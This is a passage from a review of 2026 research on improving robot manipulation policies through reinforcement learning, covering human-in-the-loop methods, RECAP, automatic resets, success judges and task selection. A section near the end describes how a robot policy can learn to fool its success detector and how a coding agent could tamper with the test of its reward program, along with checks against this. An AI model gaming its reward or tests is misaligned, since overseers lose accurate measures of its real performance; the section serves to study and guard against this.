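Several other 2026 papers start from the same complaint about HIL-SERL. *GAINS* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for assuming that human feedback is reliable, and *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that treating every step of a rescued episode alike gives credit to the wrong actions. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. It trains a separate value estimate on successful human experience and uses it as a floor for the critic's estimates, so that the critic cannot undervalue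 good human actions. It also ranks up to ten of the robot's actions before each takeover below what the person would have done. Finally, it lets the policy improve without a penalty for differing from the person, as long as its actions stay close to human ones. On five tasks, the robot reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, and its final success rates were 91.7% to 100%.

### Training a small policy on top of a frozen VLA

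HIL-SERL and SiLRI train the policy for each task from scratch, although a VLA can already do most steps of many tasks. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a VLA that can pick up an electric screwdriver but struggles to fit it to a tiny screw. The tip is about 10 centimetres from where the gripper holds the tool, so a one-degree error in the tool's angle moves the tip by 1.7 millimetres, but the task needs sub-millimetre accuracy. Reinforcement learning could fix this last step, but a whole VLA is too big to retrain on the robot between attempts.

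The company's method, RL tokens (RLT), leaves the VLA frozen and trains a small policy and critic on a short summary of the VLA's internal signals, called the RL token. An added network compresses the signals into this token. During preparation, a second network has to reconstruct the original signals from the token, which forces it to keep the important information. The policy and critic are light enough to update hundreds of times a second.

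The small policy also receives the VLA's proposed movement and learns to edit it. A penalty keeps the edited movement close to the proposal unless the critic scores a different movement higher. At random moments in training, the system hides the proposal so that the small policy cannot succeed by copying it. A person can also intervene, and the corrections become part of the same training.

Physical Intelligence tested RLT on driving the screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a network cable and a power cord. The most precise part of each task became up to three times faster. Training on the network cable used 15 minutes of robot data, collected over two hours because of resets and other overhead. Afterwards, the median insertion took 66 steps, compared with 146 for a person steering the robot and 228 for the VLA alone. Half of the robot's attempts were faster than any demonstration.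 The company charts successes per ten minutes but gives no trial counts, so the reliability of these gains is hard to judge.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *BEE* that RLT handles corrections badly. When a person takes over, RLT replaces the VLA's proposal in the stored data with the correction. The small policy therefore trains partly with human actions as input, but after deployment it receives only VLA proposals.

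BEE stores both. A separate model learns to predict how a person would change a given proposal, and how consistent people are for each joint. The limit on the policy is then

average of (policy's action − predicted human action)² / σ² ≤ 0.3

where σ is the predicted spread for that joint, and the average covers every joint and time step. On a phone-charging task, the spread of people's corrections differed by a factor of three between joints. A deviation of 0.1 adds 1 to the sum where σ is 0.1, but only 0.11 where σ is 0.3. SiLRI has a single limit for the whole arm and cannot make that distinction.

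Zhao, Yan and colleagues compared the methods on three real tasks and one simulated task. Each method received 90 episodes of robot data per real task and 45 for the simulated task, and was tested in 60 trials per task.

| Task | VLA alone | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 58% | 100% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 22% | 85% |
| Aligning a cloth with a frame | 37% | 73% | 90% |
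| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 77% | 90% |
| Average | 38.8% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

RLT has no public code, so Zhao, Yan and colleagues wrote their own version, which may not perform as well as the original. The comparison also measures learning speed more than final performance. With about three times as much data, RLT reached 96.7% on the charger. The charger and cloth figures cover only the final precise phase. BEE's clearest advantage is on the snack packet, where the VLA never succeeded and RLT barely improved it. When the team replaced the joint-by-joint limit with a single limit, BEE did just as well on the charger but far worse on the packet.

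DAgger, which imitates the corrections, cut the VLA's success rate on the charger from 90% to 63%. HIL-SERL and SiLRI scored 0% on the snack packet and the bowl, with the operator in control for more than 90% of the training steps. They start without a VLA and had only tens of episodes to learn tasks that last up to a minute, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do with more training.

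### Humanoids

The start of a takeover is most awkward on a humanoid, because the operator has to match the pose of its whole body and two multi-fingered hands, usually without touch feedback. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, presents a method for such takeovers.

ROVE divides each episode into the robot's own attempt, the operator's adjustment and the recovery. It subtracts 1 point for every step and 500 for a failure. It also subtracts 500 at the end of the adjustment, so the value function scores everything up to that point as leading to failure and scores the recovery by how quickly it finishes the task. Because the value function scores situations, not robot actions, it can also learn from videos of people doing the task with their own hands.

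Averaging over so much clumsy data would make success look unlikely in most situations, so ROVE gives more weight to outcomes that beat its current estimate. With its weighting parameter at 0.9, for example, an outcome above the estimate would count nine times as much as one below it. ROVE then labels the best 30% of actions as good and fine-tunes the VLA on all the labelled data. The next section covers this approach in more detail.

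Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping marks off a whiteboard (20 trials) and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster (30 trials). Human-gated DAgger, using the same interventions, did worse than the original policy on both tasks and often hesitated.

The evidence for where to place the 500-point penalty is weaker. *ROVE* reports that moving it to the start of the takeover lowered whiteboard success to 50%, from 80% with the full system. But that test also used a longer planning horizon, which by itself lowers success to 65%. Moving the penalty therefore accounts for the drop from 65% to 50%, or three trials out of 20.

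### One short task at a time, with a person present

These methods mostly produce policies specialized to one task and setup. HIL-SERL trained its twelve policies separately, and the robot's starting position varied by at most 8 cm, or not at all in three of the tasks. Luo and colleagues did not test the policies in unstructured places. Training at the workplace closes the deployment gap for that setup, but the evidence does not show that the result would hold at another bench. RLT and BEE start from more general models, but BEE's VLA first needed 200 to 900 demonstrations of each task.

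The movements are also short. HIL-SERL's longest episodes lasted 20 seconds. To assemble the whole IKEA shelf, it ran three policies in sequence, with pre-programmed movements in between and up to two attempts at each stage. RLT and BEE handle longer jobs partly by leaving the easy stretches to the VLA. Luo and colleagues are unsure whether their method would work for much longer tasks, because longer tasks need more practice.

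A person also has to be present throughout training. For the memory card, someone had to supervise the whole 90-minute session, which included 32,000 recorded steps, or about 53 minutes of movement. For the cable, the dashboard, the handover and the timing belt, a person also reset the scene by hand. Even with BEE, the operator controlled the robot for 65% of the steps while it learned to align the cloth. Some teams are trying to automate the person's role, and *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training with automatic interventions matched or beat HIL-SERL's training time on five of six tasks.

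## Improving a large pre-trained robot model from its own attempts

HIL-SERL and RLT train small networks on movements that last seconds, with a person standing by. Folding laundry or assembling a box can take minutes and can go wrong at many more points. Physical Intelligence therefore developed RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"), a method that retrains an entire VLA on its own attempts. The model it produced in November 2025, π\*0.6, has about five billion parameters.

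RECAP labels every recorded action as good or bad and trains the model to imitate all of the actions, with the label as an extra input. During deployment, the model always receives the "good" label. The method depends on accurate labels, most of which come from a value function.

### Measuring progress by the time left

A person marks each episode as a success or a failure. Every step earns a reward of −1, except the last, which earns 0 in a success and a large negative reward in a failure. The rewards from any moment to the end of a successful episode therefore add up to minus the number of steps left, and for a failed episode the sum is much lower. RECAP scales these sums by the task's maximum episode length, so every value lies between −1 and 0. In a task with a 500-step maximum, −0.40 means the robot is about 200 steps from finishing, and a value close to −1 means it will probably fail.

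The value function is a vision-language model with 670 million parameters that receives the same camera images and instruction as the policy. It learns to predict what happened after each recorded moment, whereas HIL-SERL's critic learns from its own estimate for the next step. Physical Intelligence concedes that a critic like HIL-SERL's could be better in principle, but found the simpler version highly reliable. Because the value function learns from recorded outcomes, it estimates the typical result across all data sources, including people and older policies, rather than the best result achievable from that moment.

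The output is a probability for each of 201 possible values, and RECAP takes the average weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the robot has a 70% chance of finishing in 150 steps (−0.30) and a 30% chance of failing (−1). The average is −0.51. This puts speed and reliability on one scale. If the robot is sure to finish in 200 steps, a mistake that introduces a 10% chance of failure lowers the average by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, as much as wasting 30 steps. But all failures get the same value, so in the espresso task, running out of time counts the same as dropping the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee.

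### Turning progress into a tag

To judge an action, RECAP looks 50 steps ahead, which is one second of movement:

A = (rewards over the 50 steps) + (value 50 steps later) − (value now)

With a 500-step maximum, 50 steps cost 50/500 = 0.10. If the value is −0.40 now and −0.26 a second later, then

A = −0.10 − 0.26 + 0.40 = +0.04

In 50 steps, the robot went from 200 steps left to 130, so it did 70 steps' worth of work. The 20 extra steps are 0.04 of the maximum.

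If the value had risen only to −0.38, the robot would have done 10 steps' worth of work in 50, and the advantage would be −0.10 − 0.38 + 0.40 = −0.08. The advantage would be negative even though the robot got closer to finishing. Undoing earlier work lowers the advantage further. In one of Physical Intelligence's recordings, the robot's left arm swings up and crumples a shirt it has already folded. If a slip like that lowered the value from −0.40 to −0.50, the advantage would be −0.20.

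RECAP then converts the advantage into a text tag in the model's input, "Advantage: positive" for actions above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" for the rest. The company sets the threshold for each task so that a chosen share of the data is positive, which means it need not be zero. That share is about 30% of the demonstrations in pre-training and generally about 40% of the robot's own attempts in later rounds. For T-shirts and shorts, the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, so only the top 10% counted as positive. An action with an advantage of +0.04 would get a negative tag there if a tenth of the data had a higher advantage.

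Corrections skip this test and always get a positive tag, on the assumption that an expert who takes over acts well. The value function might score some of them poorly, since someone backing out of a mistake can spend a second or more without getting closer to finishing the task. The assumption is generous because operators often pause or fumble at the start of a takeover, which is why *ROVE* penalises that period. Physical Intelligence itself says that experts cannot guarantee consistent corrections or improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. The company uses corrections to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it might not find alone, and relies on the robot's own practice to refine the details.

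### Why a tag and not a policy gradient

The most common way to turn advantages into a better policy is a policy gradient, which raises the probability of actions with a high advantage and lowers the probability of the others. This requires calculating how probable each recorded action is under the model. π0.6 generates its movements by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and shifts them in a few steps into a short sequence of joint positions. Flow matching produces good movements, but there is no practical formula for how probable each one was, so Physical Intelligence had to approximate the probabilities when it tested a policy gradient for comparison.

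Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) avoids the problem by copying recorded actions and giving more weight to those with a higher advantage, much as Sirius gives more weight to corrections. But AWR largely ignores actions with low weights, which wastes much of the robot's experience.

RECAP still trains the model by imitation, and it keeps bad actions in the data, tagged as negative. Suppose the robot faces a tilted plug and pushes 60% of the time and regrips 40%, and that 10% of the pushes and 70% of the regrips earned a positive tag. Positive pushes then make up 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 of the data, and positive regrips make up 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. A model that has learned these proportions will regrip 0.28/0.34 = 82% of the time when given the positive tag.

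Training also hides the tag from 30% of the examples, so the same model learns how the robot behaves in general. RECAP can then exaggerate the difference between the two:

improved policy ∝ π(a | o) × [π(a | positive, o) / π(a | o)]^β

With β = 1, this gives the 82% above, and with β = 2, the robot regrips 97% of the time. But a high β can push movements to the extremes of what the model has learned and make the robot too aggressive. Physical Intelligence therefore relies mainly on the threshold and uses a β of 1.5 to 2.5 only where it helps.

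A tag can only favour actions already in the data. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes an entry that combined AWR with RECAP-style tags and won a prize in a robot folding contest. Its author judged the combination very good at making a first attempt cleaner, but looked to DAgger to teach the robot to recover from failures. DAgger did not help much in simulation.

### The training rounds

1. The value function and the policy pre-train on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. The policy sees tags from the start.
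2. The policy trains on demonstrations of the target task, all tagged positive.
3. Robots attempt the task. A person marks each outcome and may step in to correct mistakes.
4. The value function trains on all the data for this task so far, starting from its pre-trained version.
5. The value function gives every action a new tag, except the corrections, and the policy trains on the tagged data, also starting from its pre-trained version.
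6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, although one round is often enough for a large improvement.

Physical Intelligence restarts from the pre-trained checkpoint, meaning the saved model from step 1, because this helped prevent drift over several rounds. The restart loses no experience, because each round's data include all the earlier data. It also means that if an early value function tagged a clumsy grasp as positive and a later one corrects the tag, the new policy has never trained on the wrong tag. The company thinks continuing from the latest model might also work.

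### Results on laundry, boxes and coffee

The company measured success rates and throughput (successful completions per hour). All the robots were fixed in place and had two arms, each with a gripper.

| Task | Time limit | Robot data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 autonomous episodes per round | Over 90% success after one round; throughput up 50% after two |
| Box assembly in a factory | 600 s | 600 autonomous and 360 corrected episodes per round | Throughput fell in round one, then reached twice its starting level |
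| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 autonomous and 429 corrected episodes, one round | Throughput more than doubled; success over 90% |
| Diverse laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 500 s | 450 autonomous and 287 corrected episodes | Throughput more than doubled; success below 90% |
| One T-shirt, collar facing up | 200 s | 600 episodes per round, two rounds | 97% success |

The T-shirt and shorts task had no corrections, partly because the robot was already almost as fast as the expert and corrections became hard to give. The robot improved from practice alone, and after the first round it improved mostly in speed. For espresso and diverse laundry, the failure rate fell by about half.

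In box assembly, the success rate rose in both rounds, but throughput fell in the first. Physical Intelligence explains that a long task needs more data before its throughput improves significantly. After the second round, the robot folded and labelled boxes within the time limit in about 90% of attempts, and most of the remaining failures across the four stages were timeouts.

The collar experiment tested whether RECAP could remove one known mistake. The team laid an orange T-shirt on the table in a position from which the existing policy often folded it wrongly, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. Two rounds of 600 episodes amount to at most 67 hours of movement, or about 22 hours for each of the three robots, not counting resets. That is a reasonable amount of robot time for fixing an important fault, but the experiment covers only one shirt in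 one starting position. The company presents the 97% success rate as the result of reinforcement learning without any corrections, while its appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. The result is therefore good evidence that the full method can remove a specific fault, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can do so without corrections.

For comparison, the team trained policies on the T-shirt and shorts data with AWR and with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. PPO was stable only when the team kept each update very small, and then it performed poorly. AWR reached a reasonable success rate, but its policy was much slower. Both fell far short of RECAP and struggled to improve on the policy trained only on demonstrations. AWR started from a version of the model without tag pre-training, which may explain some of its shortfall. The comparison also lacks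 a simple baseline that copies the robot's successful attempts and discards the rest.

Physical Intelligence also ran the robots for long stretches. According to the paper, π\*0.6 made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, although the company's announcement describes a run from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., or 18 hours. In a home that was new to it, the robot folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a little over two hours without interruption. It also assembled and labelled 59 boxes that a factory used for chocolates. These runs show endurance, but only the laundry run tested the policy somewhere new, and the company gives no count of failed attempts for any of them.

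Physical Intelligence names several limits of RECAP. People still have to label outcomes, step in and reset the scene. The robot explores little, because it mostly repeats actions that are already likely under its policy, with some random variation and human corrections. That works when the first policy is already reasonable, as it was in all these tasks. RECAP also trains in batches, which the company chose for convenience.

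### Tests by other groups

Other groups have found smaller benefits, or none. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) tested RECAP on a chess-playing robot. Plain copying of the robot's attempts led to 30% success, three versions of RECAP reached 30% to 31%, and copying only the successful attempts reached 33%. With about twice as much training, the figures were 32%, 29% to 32%, and 34%, respectively. One RECAP version had no value function and tagged every moment of a successful episode as positive. It did about as well as the others, so the value function's finer judgments added little in this task.

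Corrections helped somewhat. When the chess data included about 1,000 attempts with human coaching, RECAP scored 35% on the harder tests, compared with 30% for plain copying. On the easier tests, RECAP scored 46% and plain copying scored 50%.

A policy can also learn to ignore its advantage input. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) tested an older method, RCP-A, which gives the policy the advantage as a number. On 20 simulated tasks, changing the requested advantage had effectively no impact on performance. RECAP instead uses a tag with two values and can strengthen its effect with β, but a team using it could run the same check by comparing the robot's behaviour under each tag.

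The negative results may partly reflect incomplete copies of the method. *RePO-VLA* (2026) notes that no official code or model was available at submission, so it used an open-source reproduction and tested only the tagging component. *DistAL* (2026) filled in details missing from the original paper. The RECAP baseline in *Learning from Fleet Experience* starts from a policy that had never trained with tags, whereas π\*0.6 trained with them throughout its pre-training. If tags work only after pre-training on that scale, smaller teams will struggle to use the method.

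### One general model from many specialists

RECAP produces a separate specialist for each task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Physical Intelligence used the specialists' experience to help train a single general model. Its training data include demonstrations of varying quality, attempts by earlier models, and the attempts that π\*0.6 made during its reinforcement learning.

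Each training example can be labeled with the episode's length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake at that point. People assign the quality scores and mark the mistakes, and these labels serve the same purpose as the value function's tags in RECAP. During deployment, the robot's input always specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed near the fast end of the recorded episodes.

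Without further training on each task, π0.7 matched the π\*0.6 specialists on their own tasks and had higher throughput on diverse laundry and boxes. It did worse on every task when the team left out either the quality descriptions or the attempts by earlier models. The second comparison removed all of those attempts, not only the ones from reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much the specialists' practice contributed. Still, a company can apparently keep what a specialist learns without running a separate model for every task.

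### Results from customer sites

In 2026, robots working for customers mostly improved through a simpler method than RECAP, fine-tuning on recorded actions. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from two partner companies that fine-tuned π0.6 this way. Weave Robotics folds laundry at a San Francisco laundromat, where remote staff step in when a fold goes wrong. Adding Weave's data to the model's pre-training cut repeated missed grasps by 42% and interventions by 50% per load. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, and one ran for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. A person steps in when the model falters, and those interventions become training data for the next version.

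The partners wrote these accounts themselves and do not give the number of loads behind the laundromat comparison. The accounts do show the deployment loop working at a business that needs the job done. But the loop is slow, because Weave's data improved the robot only after being used to pre-train a new model.

In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a service that lets other firms run a similar loop. Its announcement, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), describes customers who collect demonstrations, train a model, test it on their robots and use the failures to decide what to record next. One customer, Almond, got a model that removes rough edges from parts for its own robot arms in four days. Most of the robots depended on a model running in the cloud, which caused network problems at some sites. The announcement gives no success rates.

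### Adapting without changing the weights

A robot trained with RECAP cannot learn from a failure until the next training round finishes. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shortens that delay to a single attempt by giving the robot a memory. A small added network receives the robot's recent observations, actions and rewards, and adjusts the signals that pass from the VLA's image and language component to its action component. During deployment, the contents of the memory change but all network weights stay fixed.

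Shi and colleagues first teach the added network to use the memory by training it on sequences of episodes in which performance improves. For the real robot, they began with the VLA's own attempts. A person then corrected the first third of each episode, later the first two thirds, and finally all of it. Trained on these sequences in order, the network learns to do better as its record of past attempts grows.

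The robot had to put fruit in a bowl or on a plate, in 45 runs of four attempts each. The original π0.5 succeeded 46.7% of the time. The new system succeeded on 42.2% of first attempts, when its memory was empty, and on 62.2% of fourth attempts. The gain over π0.5 is seven more successes in 45, which could be chance. A simulation with 12 tasks gives stronger evidence. The average success rate there rose from 50.9% to 63.4%, compared with 60.0% for reinforcement learning that updates the model's weights. The gain was smaller, at 7.3 percentage points, on the six tasks absent from training.

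Another test isolated the effect of the memory. The robot had to put a power adapter on one of two coloured plates without being told which was correct, and it received a reward of 1 or 0 after each attempt. Over 44 runs, its success rate rose after the first reward, which suggests that it used the result of one attempt to choose the plate in the next. The method speeds up adaptation, but someone or something still has to score every attempt.

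## Letting robots practise with little supervision

A person who trains the charger robot with HIL-SERL corrects its movements, pulls the plug out after each success, teaches the system what success looks like, and notices when the gripper is jammed against the faceplate. If the robot has several tasks, the person also decides which one it tries next. The robot can practise without supervision only when something else does all of these jobs.

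### Resetting the scene

A long-standing way to avoid manual resets is to pair a task with its reverse. *SERL* (2024), the predecessor of HIL-SERL, can train two policies at once, each with its own critic and reward. One moves an object into a bin and the other brings it back, so every success by one policy prepares the scene for the other. *RoboCat* (2023), a policy trained on many manipulation tasks, applied the same idea more broadly, with a pool of policies for different tasks that helped reset the scene for one another during testing.

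Pairing a task with its reverse stops working when an attempt fails in a way the reverse task does not cover, for example when the plug lands behind the socket. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Find Something You Can't Do* that restoring a scene after an arbitrary failure can be harder than the original task, so a robot that could do it would have little need to practise. Their system, FIND, leaves the scene as it is and looks for a task to practise from there. It has eight tasks in four reversible pairs: putting a cube in a bowl or taking it out, stacking or unstacking cubes, opening or closing a drawer, and hanging up a mug or taking it down. If the robot drops the cube beside the bowl, it can try again or stack the cube instead. The approach still depends on someone choosing tasks that lead back into one another, which would be difficult for a job like gluing.

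Coding agents, which are AI models that write and run programs, can also program the reset. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave these agents tools for finding objects and planning arm movements. In one task, the robot inserts a graphics card into a computer. To reset the task, the agent's program locates the slot, grips the card while checking the motor torque for slippage, pulls it out and carries it back to the start. People help to set up each task once, and every robot then uses the same program.

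*From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar programs, but only for the difficult parts of long tasks. If a failed attempt leaves the starting conditions intact, the robot tries again. If it has lifted a LEGO brick, it lowers the brick and lets go. It cannot pull a properly seated earbud out of its case or pick one up off the floor, so a person does these things.

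These short resets make practice faster but less varied. When the robot practises inserting earbuds, the case starts at nearly the same angle each time, whereas in the full task the angle depends on how the previous stage went. A correction learned in practice may therefore not work in the full task. To address this, Su and colleagues train a new network from time to time on all the successes so far and a sample of the failures. Without this step, success rates fell on both the insertions and the whole earbud task.

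### Judging whether an attempt worked

*MT-Opt* (2021) trained a detector to score each task 0 or 1 for success from the final image of each attempt, while several robots practised tasks chosen at random. Hand-written rules could also judge success, but they could be too strict. The RoboCat team found that a rule for stacking objects missed clear successes because it required the arm to finish at a certain height, so they counted the successes by eye.

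Recent systems can use a general vision-language model to judge whether an attempt succeeded. FIND gives the model the instruction and two photographs, one taken before the attempt and one after. The model needs the first photograph because an open drawer isn't evidence of success if it was already open. On 100 pairs of photographs labelled by people, five commercial models were right 95% to 100% of the time. FIND uses the best of them, GPT-5.6 Terra, which made no mistakes and answered in 2.6 seconds on average. A test of 100 pairs can't rule out an error rate of 3%, which would mean about 14 wrong rewards in one of FIND's six-hour practice runs.

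Some outcomes are hard to judge from camera images. An earbud resting on its case looks the same as one that is properly seated, so Su and colleagues had a person check the automatic labels for that task. Other sensor data can help. For a task in which the robot pushes a pin into a hole, ENPIRE's reward program combines the camera's view of the alignment with the gripper's depth and an estimate of the contact force.

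### Rewarding progress with predicted steps-to-go

A single verdict at the end of a one-minute attempt gives the robot little to learn from. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, get a reward for every step from a prediction of how much longer the task will take. They fine-tune a vision-language model on demonstrations to do two things: copy the person's actions, and predict how many steps remain until the goal. The demonstrations supply the right answer for the second objective, since the end of each recording is known. The reward is

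r = d(o_t, g) − d(o_{t+1}, g)

where d is the predicted number of steps to goal g, and o_t and o_{t+1} are the observations before and after an action. If the charger robot goes from 40 predicted steps to 38, the reward is 2. If it drops the plug and the prediction jumps from 38 to 90, the reward is −52. An attempt counts as a success when d falls below a very small threshold, which proved much more reliable than training the model to answer yes or no.

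RECAP also measures progress by the time left, but its value function needs a person to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Ghasemipour and colleagues' robots do not need these marks. A frozen copy of the model does the scoring, so training the policy cannot change how it is scored.

They tested this on real robots that push blocks around a table. After about 20 hours of practice on three or four robots, the success rate rose from about 62% to 87%. Practice added only about 3% to the number of episodes of this kind in the full demonstration dataset. One person watched all the robots and gave no labels, but reset a table when a block fell off or nobody had shuffled the blocks for a few minutes. They then replaced the blocks with an artificial banana, which the training data for the policy and the reward model did not include. Eight hours of practice on two robots raised success from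 about 63% to 85%, and the robots learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips so that it didn't spin. Pushing objects on a flat surface is simple manipulation, but the banana result suggests that a reward model can still be useful when a deployed robot meets an unfamiliar object.

### When the robot learns to fool the judge

Reinforcement learning makes any rewarded behaviour more common, including behaviour rewarded by mistake. Suppose the charger robot's success detector uses one fixed camera, and from that angle a plug leaning against the faceplate looks inserted. The robot leans the plug there by accident in a few early attempts. Leaning takes three seconds and inserting takes five, so under HIL-SERL's discount the false success is worth nearly twice as much as the real one. The policy shifts towards leaning, and the recorded success rate rises while the real one falls. Even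 if the detector was accurate on its original images, it now misjudges most of the images it receives.

Steps-to-go rewards prevent one version of this. Apart from discounting, the rewards in an attempt add up to the first prediction of steps remaining minus the last, so a robot gains nothing by undoing and repeating its progress. It can still gain by reaching a scene that the model wrongly predicts is nearly finished. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that success rates could fall if practice continued after they peaked, and they suspect that the policy had over-optimised the reward. They did not establish the cause or describe a specific exploit, so the drop is a warning sign but not clear evidence that the robot exploited the model's errors.

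The most direct check is to have people score some attempts as well. In FIND, people judged 20 attempts at each task after every 20,000 steps of practice, and the system did not train on these attempts. At the end, people scored the robot at 71.9% and the AI judge at 70.4%. If the robot had learned to fool the judge, the judge's score should have been well above the people's.

Other checks make the judge less likely to err. ENPIRE's program for checking whether a zip tie is threaded uses two cameras, because a strap that misses the head can appear to pass through it in one view. Su and colleagues' programs wait for an event such as the gripper opening, can require the result to hold across several images, and refer uncertain cases to a person.

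A coding agent that writes a reward program could also tamper with the test of that program. Xiao and colleagues let the agent study its errors on a labelled test set but blocked it from training on that set or changing how the score was calculated.

Another option is to keep correcting the reward model while the robot practises. SiLRI's operator does this with a foot pedal. Zhou, Ao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real-Robot Arm Manipulation*, start with a large pre-trained model that scores progress but often misjudges a particular robot's movements. Their method, ARHI, keeps that model frozen and learns small updates on top of it from occasional human interventions, which it converts into frequent training signals for both the reward model and the policy. Across six real tasks, ARHI needed 28.0% less human effort than other methods, and its performance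 dropped 47.6% less when conditions changed, so if another method lost 20 percentage points, ARHI would lose about 10. It still needs a person to notice mistakes.

### Choosing what to practise

Random choice, as in MT-Opt, spends robot time on tasks that the robot has already mastered. FIND gives each task a weight

w = max(ε, 1 − p)

where p is the success rate over the last 20 attempts and ε is a small minimum. It then picks among the tasks that are possible in the current scene, in proportion to their weights. Suppose the robot could open the drawer (90% success), stack the cubes (60%) or hang up the mug (30%). The weights are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, so it practises the mug 58% of the time, stacking 33% and the drawer 8%. The minimum keeps mastered tasks in rotation, which allows the system to notice if the robot gets worse at them.

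Over five runs, FIND's average success rate across the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%, and the rate rose far less without the weights. The weighting rule gives the highest weight to a task that the robot cannot do at all, although hopeless attempts teach it little. The tests avoided this weakness, and Fang and colleagues assume that the VLA can already do every task some of the time.

In a long task, early failures also limit practice on later stages. If a robot completes each of the first two stages 60% of the time, only 36% of its attempts reach the third. Su and colleagues have people identify the stages where the VLA fails, and the robot then practises those stages separately, each with its own reward. After 29 minutes of practice, the robot's success rate at moving a cable from one router to another rose from 50% to 95%. After 17 minutes, the share of LEGO bricks it sorted in time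 rose from 54% to 82%. Three other methods given the same amount of robot time improved little on average, and one of them did worse than the original policy. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, and the practice times exclude resets.

In ENPIRE, coding agents choose the training method too. Eight robot stations each have their own agent, which tests a different idea and copies what works from the others. With eight stations instead of one, learning to push a T-shaped block into place took about two hours instead of five. But the robots stood idle while the agents read logs and wrote code, and the share of idle time grew with the number of stations. When the agents had to write control programs for the block task without training a network, all three AI models tested succeeded in simulation, but two failed on the real robot.

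Xiao and colleagues report 99% success on several precise tasks, allowing the robot up to eight retries. If tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on only 40% of them would reach 99% within nine tries. The 99% figure is useful for robots that can safely try again, but it is weak evidence of how often the first attempt works.

Earlier systems relied more on knowledge that people built in for each task. In *Continuously Improving Mobile Manipulation with Autonomous Real-World RL* (Mendonca, Panov and colleagues, 2024), four-legged Spot robots practised four tasks, including moving chairs and sweeping. The system used basic knowledge of each task to steer exploration towards the objects, and kept the robots from lingering near the goal, where there was little left to learn. Average success reached 80%, three to four times that of earlier approaches. FIND and ENPIRE use general AI models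 for more of this work, although people still choose the tasks.

### Getting out of dead ends

A robot can waste most of its practice time pushing a misaligned plug against a socket. AutoSERL, the system in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, uses a recorded demonstration to get the robot moving again. Before practice, the team marks two recovery points on the recording, one at a safe distance from the socket and one where the plug is in stable contact with it. The robot counts as stuck if it is between these points and has advanced less than 5 mm along the recorded path in 20 steps. It then moves back to the safe point and replays the recording up to the point of contact.

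A second rule guides the robot back if it strays more than 2 cm from the path, but only towards points further along. Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions, all automatic help stops permanently. When the help was never switched off, performance on a drawer-opening task peaked and then declined.

AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 test attempts on each of six tasks after 8 to 45 minutes of training. With 20 demonstrations and the same training time, SERL never succeeded on four of the tasks, and its best result was 20 out of 50. AutoSERL inserted a plug in 54 steps, compared with 99 in the demonstration. When the team removed the recovery points but kept the rule about straying, the robot did worse than SERL, because the rule could lead it into positions it couldn't leave. These tests used fixed starting positions, and a person still labelled every success.

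*UniIntervene* detects a dead end from stalled progress instead of a stationary arm. It calculates a risk score

R = (1 − V) × Σ γⁱ (ε − ΔVᵢ)

where V is the estimated progress from 0 to 1, ΔVᵢ is how much that estimate changed i steps ago, ε is the expected gain per step, and γ gives older steps less weight. One bad step adds little, but a run of steps without progress pushes the score over a threshold. The same stall counts seven times as much at V = 0.3 as at V = 0.9, so the system is slower to interrupt a nearly finished attempt.

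The robot then searches a memory of past interventions for the most similar situation and moves toward a good position it reached later in that episode. Across five tasks, a person controlled 14.6% of the steps, 57% less than with HIL-SERL, and average success was 88%, seven percentage points higher. Recovery is less reliable for failures unlike any in the memory.

UniIntervene learns when and how to help before practice begins, so its judgement can become outdated as the policy improves. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (October 2026), learns during practice whether to leave the policy in control, steer the robot back to a demonstrated path or run a program written for the task. Each use of help carries a small cost. The system also withholds help at regular intervals, since it might otherwise keep choosing the dependable program and never discover that the policy had improved. It compared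 all four methods on five tasks:

| Method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

The last row makes the robot look more independent than it was. People or automatic helpers controlled 56% of the training steps, and without the task program the robot never succeeded on either of the two tasks used to test the program's contribution. Much of the human work had therefore moved to preparing that program. The figures for human control also count only steering, although a person remained available to take over in an emergency.

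AutoSERL's lower score shows that a stored recovery may handle only a narrow range of failures. Its own tests all began with the object already in the robot's hand. In a task that required picking up a ring, the gripper closed on nothing, and AutoSERL returned the arm to the recorded path without reopening the gripper, so the robot continued without the ring.

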